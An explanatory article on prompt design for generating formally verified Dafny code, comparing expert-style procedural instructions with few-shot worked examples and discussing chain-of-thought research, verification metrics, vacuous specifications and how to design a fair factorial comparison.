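# Expert-style procedural prompts and few-shot examples for generating code and specifications

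## Background: prompts, generated code and formal specifications

A large language model can write a function and, in some programming languages, can also write a precise statement of what the function must do, so that a separate program can try to prove that the two agree. The text that the model receives is called the prompt. A *procedural prompt* sets out the steps an expert would follow: fix the inputs and outputs, decide what must be true before and after the function runs, write the code, then add whatever the proof still needs. A *few-shot prompt* instead contains a few solved instances of the task, called *worked examples*, which here are functions that people have already written and verified. Researchers often combine the two, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which part was responsible for the result.

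### How a prompt steers a model

A language model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. A prompt works by changing which continuations are probable. If the prompt is only a bare request for a function in a rare language, many continuations are plausible, including some in the wrong syntax. If it contains five solved problems and a sixth without a solution, the most likely continuation is a solution in the same format as the first five. Because the picking is usually partly random, the same prompt can produce a correct program on one run and a broken one on the next.

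The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompt date from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt includes as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The examples do not change the model's weights. GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one that appeared in its training data. This is a concern for programming languages that barely occur in the training data, since the model may have little to recognise.

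Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate reasoning before its answer, came two years later in two versions. The first, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used worked examples that include the reasoning. An ordinary example says that Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, then gives the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought example adds that two cans of three make six and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria had left after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6. It answered 27 after the ordinary example and 9, correctly, after the one with the steps. Only models of around 100 billion parameters improved; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary examples.

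Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect by instruction, with no examples at all. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. Their comparison on two sets of arithmetic word problems, with an OpenAI model of the time, comes close to separating the effect of telling from the effect of showing (figures are percentages correct):

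| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight worked examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight worked examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight worked examples with reasoning, plus the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

Examples with only finished answers helped a little. The single sentence "Let's think step by step" helped a great deal, and examples with visible reasoning helped somewhat more. Each few-shot figure comes from a single run, so the small gaps at the bottom of the table mean little. "Let's think step by step" contains no expertise, since it instructs the model to reason without specifying how. The table doesn't test the more specific kind of prompt that lays out an expert's procedure.

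Those models are long obsolete, and many current ones write out intermediate reasoning without any such prompting. But people still use both routes when they build prompts. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, a survey by Yu, He and colleagues (2023), defines a chain-of-thought prompt as one with demonstrations, textual instructions or both.

### A specification in Dafny

A formal specification states, in a language a machine can check, what a program must do. Dafny is a programming language with such statements built in, along with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, illustrate it with a method (Dafny's word for a procedure) that finds the smallest element of an array. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

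```dafny
method FindSmallest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> m <= a[j]
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && m == a[j]
{
  m := a[0];
  for i := 1 to a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> m <= a[j]
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < i && m == a[j]
  {
    if a[i] < m { m := a[i]; }
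  }
}
```

The method has six lines of annotation and a five-line body. The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the method runs. Here it requires the array to have at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method returns. One states that the result `m` is no larger than any element, and the other that `m` equals some element. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, conditions that hold before the loop and after every pass through it. In this notation, `==>` means "implies" and `:=` assigns a value.

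The verifier checks the method without running it. It turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. If Z3 proves them all, the method meets its specification for every array that the precondition allows.

The verifier assumes the precondition inside the method and requires it to be proved at each call. Without the precondition, the proof fails because the array could be empty, and an empty array has no `a[0]`. The loop would fail too, since Dafny's reference manual defines a `for` loop to include a check that the lower bound does not exceed the upper one, and with an empty array the bounds are 1 and 0. Changing the method's body would not help, because the second postcondition requires an element equal to `m` and an empty array has no elements.

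The postconditions matter mostly to the rest of the program. Dafny's introductory guide explains that when the verifier checks code that calls a method, it uses only the method's annotations and ignores its body. Suppose a caller passes in the array 1, 2, 3 and asserts that the result is 1. The `forall` postcondition implies that the result is at most 1, and the `exists` postcondition implies that it is 1, 2 or 3, so the result must be 1. If either postcondition is removed, the verifier can no longer prove the caller's assertion. The method still verifies without the `forall` line, but so would a body that just returns `a[0]`. If the `exists` line is missing instead, a body could return one less than the smallest element and still verify.

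Loop invariants are there because the verifier can't know in advance how many passes a loop will make. It reasons about one arbitrary pass instead:

- On entry, `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, so both the `forall` and the `exists` invariants hold for the single element seen so far.
- For the pass itself, the verifier assumes the invariants for `i`, follows the body once, and proves them for `i + 1`. If `a[i]` is smaller than `m`, it becomes the new `m` and is below everything earlier; otherwise `m` stays and is still no larger than anything seen.
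- On exit, `i` equals `a.Length`. Put `a.Length` in place of `i` in the last two invariants and they turn into the two postconditions, symbol for symbol.

This match follows the Dafny guide's advice to find invariants by working backwards from the postconditions. Without the `forall` invariant, the verifier can no longer prove the `forall` postcondition, even though the code is still correct. The `exists` pair behaves the same way. Deleting the first invariant changes nothing here, because a `for` loop supplies its own bounds, but a `while` loop would need them stated.

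Loop invariants are one kind of auxiliary annotation, which people add only to help the verifier find the proof. Other kinds are assertions in the middle of the code and lemmas, which are helper facts with their own proofs. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system for generating verified Dafny and splits the model's job into program synthesis, which produces the executable code, and proof synthesis, which produces the annotations needed to verify it. A model can do well at one and badly at the other, and a failed verification alone does not show which went wrong.

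### How researchers score the output

Researchers usually evaluate ordinary code by running it. Comparing its text with a reference solution works badly because many different programs do the same thing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem in their benchmark. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they reported pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* outputs passes.

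One could generate exactly *k* outputs per problem and count, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number *n* (200 in their case), counted the *c* that passed, and computed for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* different outputs, drawn at random from the *n*, all fail. Say a model writes 5 programs for a problem, 2 of them pass, and *k* is 2. There are 10 ways to pick two programs out of five and 3 ways to pick two of the three failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of 0.4 and compute 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. That is biased, because it allows for drawing the same failed program twice.

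Pass@*k* scores depend heavily on *k*. Codex, the model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, so a pass@1 from one study is not comparable to a pass@5 from another.

Misu and colleagues adapt the idea to Dafny as verify@k. They generate *k* methods per problem and count the problem as verified if the verifier accepts any of them. This direct count is noisy. With one of their prompts, Google's PaLM-2 succeeded on 12 of 178 problems at *k* = 1 but on only 9 at *k* = 3. Extra attempts can't lower a score computed from the same outputs, so the two scores presumably came from separate batches, and a gap of three problems is weak evidence of a real difference.

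Verification covers every permitted input, whereas unit tests cover a handful, but it is only as strict as the specification, which the model often writes too. Deleting both postconditions from `FindSmallest` removes the hard part of the proof, and the `forall` and `exists` invariants can then be deleted as well. The verifier still checks that array reads stay in range, but the method verifies more easily than before. A method with the same heading and the single line `m := 0;` as its body also verifies. This is a *vacuous specification*, one so weak or empty that verification proves nothing of interest. A precondition can also make verification meaningless. Under `requires false`, any body verifies because nobody can ever call the method.

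In the study by Misu and colleagues, GPT-4 reached a verify@5 of 58% (104 of 178 problems) when given only a plain description of each problem, but 48 of the 104 verified methods had no postconditions. Excluding those 48 methods lowers the score to 31%.

A weak postcondition is harder to spot than a missing one, and recent models still write them. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of specification writing for the Rust verifier Verus, includes a problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that excludes only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

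*DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two implementations can both verify against it yet return different outputs for the same valid input. `FindSmallest` is weak without its `forall` line, since returning the first element and returning the last would both verify. With both postconditions it is strong. But a strong specification can still be wrong, as it would be here if it required the largest element. The definition also counts correct specifications as weak when the task allows several answers, such as the position of the smallest element when it occurs twice.

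Some checks take less work. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) checks only whether at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function declared in a separate specification file. In an internal audit, about 27% of components that had passed the Dafny verifier failed this check; in a rerun of another group's method on Claude Opus 4.7, about 98% did. These figures need careful interpretation, because the other group's method was not designed to link its postconditions to such a file, and `FindSmallest` would also fail because it writes its conditions inline. The caller's assertion described earlier is a more direct check. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found that such assertions consistently exposed weak postconditions, including in methods whose bodies had verified.

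### Why specification languages are harder than Python

Models have been trained on far more Python than Dafny. Codex was trained on 159 GB of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Misu and colleagues searched GitHub for Dafny and found 188 repositories. *Re:Form* (2025), a project that trained models to write Dafny, gathered what it could from across the internet and had about 1,200 samples left after cleaning.

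The shortage of Dafny training data shows up first in syntax errors. In Dafny, `requires` and `ensures` clauses go between a method's heading and its opening brace, and `invariant` clauses go between a loop's heading and its body. If a model puts an `ensures` clause one line too low, inside the braces, the file doesn't parse and the verifier checks nothing in it, however good the algorithm is. A syntax error also breaks a Python file, but models have had far more Python to learn from. With the plain description as prompt, 73 of GPT-4's outputs failed to verify, and 51 of those had parse errors. Only 3 failed on a postcondition. A worked example might prevent many of these errors just by showing valid Dafny syntax, even if it teaches nothing about constructing a proof.

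Models have improved a lot since GPT-4 was released in 2023. In January 2026, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced working annotations for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs. With repeated attempts at repair, this took two attempts on average and eight at most. The models failed on two programs, a fast modular exponentiation and a prime factorisation, whose hand-written proofs need 4 and 10 lemmas respectively.

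## Step-by-step instructions and worked examples as two separate ingredients of a prompt

A prompt can supply some of the Dafny knowledge that a model lacks, either by giving step-by-step instructions or by showing finished Dafny methods. Published studies often call either one, or a mixture of the two, "chain of thought", so it helps to define each ingredient narrowly before looking at any results.

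The instructions in a procedural prompt divide a task into steps, in the order an expert would follow, and must apply to every instance of the task. "Write the postconditions before the body" applies to any Dafny method. "Set `m` to `a[0]` and compare it with each later element" only helps with finding a minimum, so it is part of a solution rather than a procedure, even if it appears in a numbered list.

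Each example in a few-shot prompt pairs a problem, written in the same form as the one the model will be given, with a finished answer in the form the model should use. An example is suitable if it and the request could be swapped. For instance, if the request is for a method that finds the smallest element in an array, a solved problem about searching an array is suitable, because the search problem could have been the request and the smallest-element method the example.

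### Four questions under one label

The phrase "chain of thought" leaves four things open:

- Does the prompt state the steps of the task?
- Does it contain solved instances?
- Does the model write out its intermediate work?
- Does the job take one call to the model, or several?

Yu and colleagues stretch the term to cover splitting a problem into sub-problems and spreading a task over several stages. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of 58 text-based prompting techniques, complain of conflicting terminology across the whole field. At the minimal end, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, use a single sentence: "Think carefully and logically, explaining your answer step by step." Here is how that compares with three other prompts that go by the same name:

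| Chain-of-thought prompt | Steps stated | Solved instances | Work written out | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Only inside the examples | Yes | Yes | One |
| Kojima and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Two |
| Khojah and colleagues | No | No | Yes | One |
| Misu and colleagues | Only inside the examples | Yes | Yes | Two |

In *Evaluating the Ability of GPT-4o to Generate Verifiable Specifications in VeriFast*, Fan, Rego and colleagues (2024) use "chain of thought" in yet another sense, to mean instructions that follow an expert's steps, which they contrast with few-shot prompting. A report that "chain of thought helped" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these prompts the researchers used.

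Whether the model writes out its work is a separate question from what the prompt contains. Wei and colleagues tried examples in which the reasoning came after the answer. The prompt still contained reasoning, but the model had to answer before writing any of its own. It did about as well as with examples that had no reasoning, so the benefit was lost. Having the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation without any content, didn't help either.

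The number of calls matters because other work can happen between them. Schulhoff and colleagues define a prompt chain as two or more prompt templates used in succession, with the output from one filling a slot in the next. Kojima and colleagues use their second call only to extract the final answer. In other chains, ordinary software runs between the calls to do work such as checking a draft or looking up examples similar to it. Any gain from that work doesn't come from how the prompt describes the task.

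### The two-by-two grid

Suppose that every prompt gets one call and the same rule about writing out intermediate work. Two questions remain, and they give four kinds of prompt:

| | No worked examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No steps** | Plain request | Few-shot prompt |
| **Steps** | Procedural prompt | Combined prompt |

The following prompts for the smallest-element method are illustrations, not prompts from any study. The plain request comes first:

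```text
Write a Dafny method that returns the smallest element of an
array of integers. Include the preconditions, postconditions
and loop invariants it needs.
Return only the Dafny code.
```

The procedural prompt adds five steps:

```text
Write a Dafny method that returns the smallest element of an
array of integers. Include the preconditions, postconditions
and loop invariants it needs.

Work in this order:
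1. Write the heading, with the inputs and outputs.
2. Write the preconditions.
3. Write the postconditions.
4. Write the body.
5. Write the invariants of each loop, working backwards from the postconditions.

Return only the Dafny code.
```

The few-shot prompt has no steps, but it has a worked example (a real one would have several):

```text
Write a Dafny method that returns the smallest element of an
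array of integers. Include the preconditions, postconditions
and loop invariants it needs.

Example problem: report whether an array contains a zero.
Example solution:
method HasZero(a: array<int>) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> (exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == 0)
{
  found := false;
  for i := 0 to a.Length
    invariant found <==> (exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == 0)
  {
    if a[i] == 0 { found := true; }
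  }
}

Return only the Dafny code.
```

The combined prompt contains both blocks, word for word:

```text
Write a Dafny method that returns the smallest element of an
array of integers. Include the preconditions, postconditions
and loop invariants it needs.

The step-by-step instructions in a prompt can tell the model to write the heading first, with the inputs and outputs, and then the preconditions, the postconditions and the body, in that order. The last step is to write the invariants of each loop, working backwards from the postconditions.

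Example problem: report whether an array contains a zero.
Example solution:
method HasZero(a: array<int>) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> (exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == 0)
{
  found := false;
  for i := 0 to a.Length
    invariant found <==> (exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == 0)
  {
    if a[i] == 0 { found := true; }
  }
}

Return only the Dafny code.
```

All four prompts open with a request that mentions preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Otherwise, the list of steps might help only because it mentions them and the plain request doesn't. This is a real danger, since GPT-4 wrote many Dafny methods without postconditions. The choice of example also matters, because a method for finding the largest element would have given away nearly the whole answer, with only a few comparison signs to reverse.

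The last line stops the model from writing pages of notes in response to one prompt and bare code in response to another. However, Dafny invariants go above the loop body, so a model that writes only the finished method has to write them before it has finished the body, which mixes steps 4 and 5. Letting the model make notes before the code would fix this, provided that all four prompts allow it.

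Some evidence from inside language models suggests that instructions and examples work differently. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They identified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that contributed most when a Llama model picked up the task from an instruction, and the 20 that contributed most when it picked up the task from examples. The two lists shared only 7 heads in the models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. Adding the activity patterns from both lists to a model usually worked better than adding one, though for some models adding the same pattern twice did about as well. The study supports treating instructions and examples as separate ingredients, but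 it did not test expert-style steps, because its instructions were short statements of the task with no procedure.

### Hard cases

"Let's think step by step" names no steps, which is why Kojima and colleagues could use it unchanged for arithmetic, coin flips and common-sense questions. It therefore counts as a plain request. The wording of a related technique, Plan-and-Solve, is harder to classify. As quoted in *The Prompt Canvas* (2024), it tells the model to first "understand the problem and devise a plan". Those are two steps, but they apply to almost any task and contain nothing about how experts do this particular one, so it seems best to count this as a plain request too. The boundary is blurry, and "write the tests before the code" could fall on either side, depending on how narrowly one describes the task.

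"You are an expert" gives the model a role but no procedure. Schulhoff and colleagues list the role as a separate component from the directive, which states the task. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026), a study of about 57,600 prompts collected from software on GitHub, also treats the role separately, with "role specification" as one of the 42 kinds of instruction in its scheme. According to *Principled Personas* (2025), researchers often add expert roles on the unstated assumption that they make a model more competent, but the paper requires only that such a role do no harm. A role can also include other material. Every prompt that Misu and colleagues tested contained a role, but the one in their few-shot prompt also described the assistant as good at finding loop invariants.

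A test case describes what the requested function should do, while a worked example shows a finished solution to another task. Stating that the array 1, 2, 3 should give 1, for instance, doesn't show the model a finished Dafny method. Khojah and colleagues confusingly call such input-output pairs "few-shot". Their prompt for a function that formats a time given in nanoseconds lists two inputs with their expected outputs. They acknowledge that the usual pattern would pair a task description with a complete function, but found it impractical for users, who would have to decide which other tasks to include. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) use the term the same way in a partial replication, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. The "few-shot" results in both studies therefore concern the effect of clarifying the request, and they don't show what effect a solved neighbouring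 problem would have.

When software retrieves a passage from a Dafny tutorial and adds it to a prompt, the passage's content determines which kind of ingredient it is. A paragraph on what `ensures` means is knowledge, which Schulhoff and colleagues would class as "additional information". A complete listing with the problem it solves is a worked example, and advice such as finding invariants by working backwards from the postconditions is procedure.

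Step-annotated examples, such as those in the Dafny prompt of Misu and colleagues, combine both ingredients. An annotated version of `HasZero` might include the line "Step 3: determine the postconditions. In this case, `found` is true exactly when some element is zero." The text before "In this case" is procedure and would fit any method, while the rest is specific to the example. Such a prompt becomes procedural if only the general headings are kept, or an ordinary few-shot prompt if only the problem and the finished code are kept. The examples of Wei and colleagues are harder to separate this way because they contain the working for particular sums and no general headings, so a model has to infer the procedure from the instances.

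### Turning an expert's practice into a prompt

Misu and colleagues describe how they write a Dafny method themselves. They begin with the signature (the heading with its inputs and outputs), think about the preconditions and postconditions, and write the body. Then they try different assertions and invariants until the verifier accepts the method. Someone who turns a habit like this into instructions has to spell out several decisions that an expert makes without thinking.

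Each step should come after the steps it depends on. Postconditions refer to the result by name, so the heading has to exist first. Invariants depend on both the postconditions and the loop. The body could in principle come before the postconditions, but it is better placed after them. A model that has already written a faulty body may write postconditions that describe what the faulty code does, and the verifier would accept them.

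Each step should leave something behind that a person or a program can check. "Think carefully about the postconditions" leaves nothing. A better third step for the smallest-element prompt might look like this (again an illustration):

```text
3. Write one `ensures` clause for each fact that a caller may
   rely on. Put the clauses between the heading and the opening
   brace. Then look for a wrong result that would satisfy all of
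   them. If there is one, add a clause that rules it out.
```

If the model has written only the `forall` clause, this search should find a value one less than the smallest element and lead the model to add the `exists` clause. An outside check is also possible at this point, because the caller's assertion about the array 1, 2, 3 depends on the clauses and not on the body.

The instructions also need to let the model skip a step that doesn't apply. For example, `HasZero` needs no precondition, because it works on an empty array. If the instructions call for one anyway, the model may add a precondition that the array has at least one element. The method would still verify, but callers could no longer pass it an empty array.

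Rules of syntax and placement belong in the step where they apply, as with the opening brace above. Fan and colleagues built their VeriFast prompt this way. Its instructions for a precondition first cover how to capture what the function requires of its input, then the rules on syntax and position, and then further properties such as memory safety. They didn't compare this layout with a single list of rules at the top of the prompt, so the case for it is mostly common sense.

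The remaining choice is between one prompt and a chain. A single prompt is cheaper and keeps all the material in one context. A chain needs more calls, and each call must include whatever the earlier ones produced, but software can catch a bad step before the model builds on it. If each of four steps independently comes out right 95% of the time, all four come out right with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If a perfect check follows each step and the model gets one more try after a failure, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and all four succeed about 99% of the time. This gain comes entirely from the checks and retries, not from splitting the prompt. The true gain would be smaller, because real checks miss errors and a model often repeats its mistakes.

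### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment that runs every combination of ingredients is called a factorial experiment. Khojah and colleagues ran one with five ingredients, each present or absent, which made 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each of 221 tasks. Steps and examples need only the four prompts of the grid. Here is a set of invented scores, as percentages of problems verified:

| | No examples | Examples |
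|---|---|---|
| **No steps** | 30 | 55 |
| **Steps** | 42 | 60 |

Without examples, steps add 42 − 30 = 12 points. With examples, they add only 60 − 55 = 5. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$(60 - 55) - (42 - 30) = -7$$

A negative interaction means that the ingredients overlap. Perhaps the examples already show what a good order of work produces, so the steps add less. The interaction is also −7 when calculated the other way, since examples add 25 points without steps and 18 with them.

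A study that tested only the plain request and the combined prompt would report a gain of 30 points, but it couldn't show how much of that came from the steps. Adding the steps first would credit them with 12 points and the examples with 18, while adding the examples first would credit them with 25 and the steps with 5. Both accounts are correct, and a study can show that they differ only if it scores all four prompts: the plain request, the request with steps, the request with examples, and the request with both.

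It also needs a lot of problems. With 100 problems, one output for each and independent errors in the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.42 \times 0.58 + 0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.097$$

or nearly 10 points, which swamps an interaction of 7. Bringing the error down to 3.5 points would take about 770 problems. Using the same problems in every cell and comparing them one by one usually helps, since hard problems tend to be hard under every prompt. A benchmark that is too easy causes trouble of its own. If examples alone reach 96%, steps can add at most 4 points, however good they are.

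The word-problem scores from Kojima and colleagues in the background section nearly form a two-by-two comparison of prompts with and without reasoning and with and without examples. On GSM8K, getting the model to reason added 30.3 points without examples and 33.1 with them, an interaction of +2.8 points. On MultiArith, the interaction was −1.8 points. Each few-shot score comes from one run, so neither interaction is distinguishable from zero. The method of eliciting reasoning also differed, since the prompts without examples used an extra sentence and the prompts with examples included reasoning in the examples.

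Even a complete grid can give misleading results if its prompts give the model different information about the language or the problem. The rewritten step 3 contains the rule that `ensures` clauses go above the opening brace. If the plain request lacks that rule, the procedural prompt may do better because of that one fact about Dafny's syntax, even if the order of work contributed nothing. Fan and colleagues' comparison has this weakness, because their basic prompt gave minimal context and instructions while the one with steps also explained syntax and placement. The bias can also favor the worked example, since `HasZero` shows where each clause goes and the five plain steps in the illustration above don't.

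Missing information can matter a great deal, even for Python. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had failed ten times in a row. They had the model revise its code using the test errors, then rewrite the prompt so that a fresh attempt could pass. Of the 627 successful rewrites, 57% added details of the algorithm, 44% clarified the format of inputs or outputs, 24% added sample runs and 23% added postconditions. In one case the model needed the definition of the Jacobsthal numbers (each term is the previous one plus twice the one before that), which no procedure for writing functions would have supplied. The percentages count what the rewrites contained, so they don't show which addition made the difference.

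In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the amount of detail in problem descriptions. On 60 parallel-programming problems, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 66.7% with the original descriptions and 96.7% with the most detailed ones. Part of that gain is by design, because GPT-4.1 was given the reference solutions when it wrote the detailed descriptions, and the researchers edited or regenerated 19 of them until the same Qwen model reached their target. They credit the improvement to explicit inputs and outputs, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns. But these breakdowns came from the solution to each problem, so they are hints of the `a[0]` kind rather than an expert's general procedure.

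The practical remedy is to put the shared information in every prompt. All four prompts in the grid above would include a short reference block that explains where `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` clauses go and how to write `forall` and `exists`. The steps can then refer to the block without adding facts to it. The prompts will never contain exactly the same information, because a worked example always shows some detail that the block omits, but the largest differences will be gone.

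The comparison should also control for length, since a longer prompt might change the output for reasons unrelated to its content. To address a similar problem, Davidson and colleagues built control texts with roughly the same length and probability as their instructions but no information about the task. A Dafny study could similarly replace the steps with a few lines of irrelevant text. If the procedural prompt runs as a chain of four calls, the plain request should also get four attempts and any verifier feedback the chain receives.

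A developer who only wants working code may reasonably compare two complete prompts and use the better one, without testing the steps and examples separately. But that comparison won't show whether to work next on improving the steps or verifying more examples. Examples can take a long time to produce. Misu and colleagues needed about 220 hours to produce 50 of them.

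## Why an expert's procedure might help a model, and where the argument can fail

A list of five steps is far cheaper to write than 50 verified examples, so it would be convenient if the list worked as well. The argument that it should help has four premises:

1. The expert's order of work reflects real dependencies between the parts of the output.
2. A model that follows this order can use each finished part when it writes the next.
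3. The model can carry out each step.
4. It would not have worked this way without the instructions.

If any of these is false, the argument breaks down, though the prompt might still help for some other reason.

### What experts leave out

In Dafny, later steps do depend on earlier ones, since postconditions use names from the heading and an expert works out the invariants from the postconditions. It is less clear that the steps an expert writes down match what the expert does.

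Researchers use cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods, to draw out experts' tacit knowledge about how they make decisions (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*). In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps they had compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71% of the knowledge steps, 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps. They explained how to do an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questions.

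*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports a similar finding for another emergency operation. Surgeons who described the operation from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. A structured interview with one surgeon produced a fuller and more accurate account than unaided interviews with several.

Both studies are very small, and a programmer may forget less than a surgeon because the finished code is visible. But the missing decisions are still a worry, because the plain list of heading, preconditions, postconditions, body and invariants contains none. For example, it includes the action of writing the postconditions but not the decision about whether they are strong enough.

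The list also leaves out the verifier. Misu and colleagues work in a loop with it, and an expert may have to return to a much earlier step when a proof fails. If the proof of `FindSmallest` fails at `a[0]`, for example, the expert has to add a precondition. A list of steps runs in one direction, and although one can add "if the proof fails, go back", a model that is called once, without a verifier, can only guess whether the proof would fail.

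### Why intermediate text helps a transformer

Some theory supports the second premise. Language models of this kind are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers once to produce each token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that this pass can do a huge amount of work in parallel but only a limited number of operations in sequence. Each new token becomes input to the next pass, so writing intermediate text lets the model do more operations in sequence.

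Suppose a model must work out the final order of five cups after 100 swaps, each acting on the result of the one before. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, each update is easy. If it must answer at once, it has to combine all 100 swaps within its fixed layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this puzzle in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A few layers were enough when the models used intermediate steps; otherwise they needed many layers or failed.

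*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps affects what a model can solve for an input of length *n*. If the number of steps grows only like log *n*, the model gains little. If it grows like *n*, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, which covers the cup puzzle. If it can grow like any polynomial in *n*, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These results rely on idealised versions of the transformer and, in places, on unproved conjectures in complexity theory. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

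Experiments on trained models support the same conclusion. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let open reasoning models write out their work on mathematics problems, then erased it before the models answered (*Ceiling of a Task*). Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as erasing everything, but shuffling whole sentences did none. So the models were using the content of their written work, although once it was complete they no longer needed the sentences in order.

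None of this requires the steps to come from an expert. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes an experiment in which worked examples with completely wrong reasoning helped about as much as correct ones, as long as the reasoning was coherent. The reasoning in the prompt may matter mainly because it gets the model to write out its own, which matters a great deal.

The theory also gives less reason to expect a gain for code than for arithmetic. An answer such as "9" leaves no room for intermediate steps, but a Dafny method runs to a hundred tokens or more, and the model can use all the earlier tokens when generating later ones. The postconditions come before the body, so the model can use them when generating the body.

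### How errors compound

Each extra step is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task has three steps, any mistake ruins the result, and each step has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier steps were right. The chance of success is then 0.9³, or about 73%. With five such steps, it is about 59%.

A direct answer also has to get the postconditions, body and invariants right, so the chance of error at each step is not by itself an argument against procedures. If each part would come out right only 80% of the time without the steps, a direct attempt succeeds 51% of the time, well below the procedure's success rate. If a direct attempt already succeeds 80% of the time, each of three steps has to be right about 93% of the time for the procedure to match it.

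The same arithmetic shows when an additional step is worth having. Add a fourth step that also succeeds 90% of the time, and let *r* be the new success rate of each of the other three. The longer procedure is better only if

$$0.9\,r^3 > 0.9^3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > 0.81^{1/3} \approx 0.932$$

So the extra step has to raise the other three from 90% to more than 93%. Working out the postconditions first might well do that for the body and invariants, but asking for a helper lemma on every method, including the many that don't need one, probably wouldn't. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a more general model of this trade-off, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length up to an optimum and then falls.

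The calculation assumes that every mistake ruins the final result, which is too pessimistic. Trouble writing an invariant may show that the postcondition was wrong, and the model can still fix it if the instructions allow it to revise earlier steps.

### Which tasks gained from chain of thought

If intermediate text helps by allowing more sequential work, the gains should be largest on tasks where each step needs the previous result. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic reasoning, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For everything else, average performance rose from 56.1 to 56.8. In their own tests on 14 models, as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, came from items with an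 equals sign in the question or the model's response.

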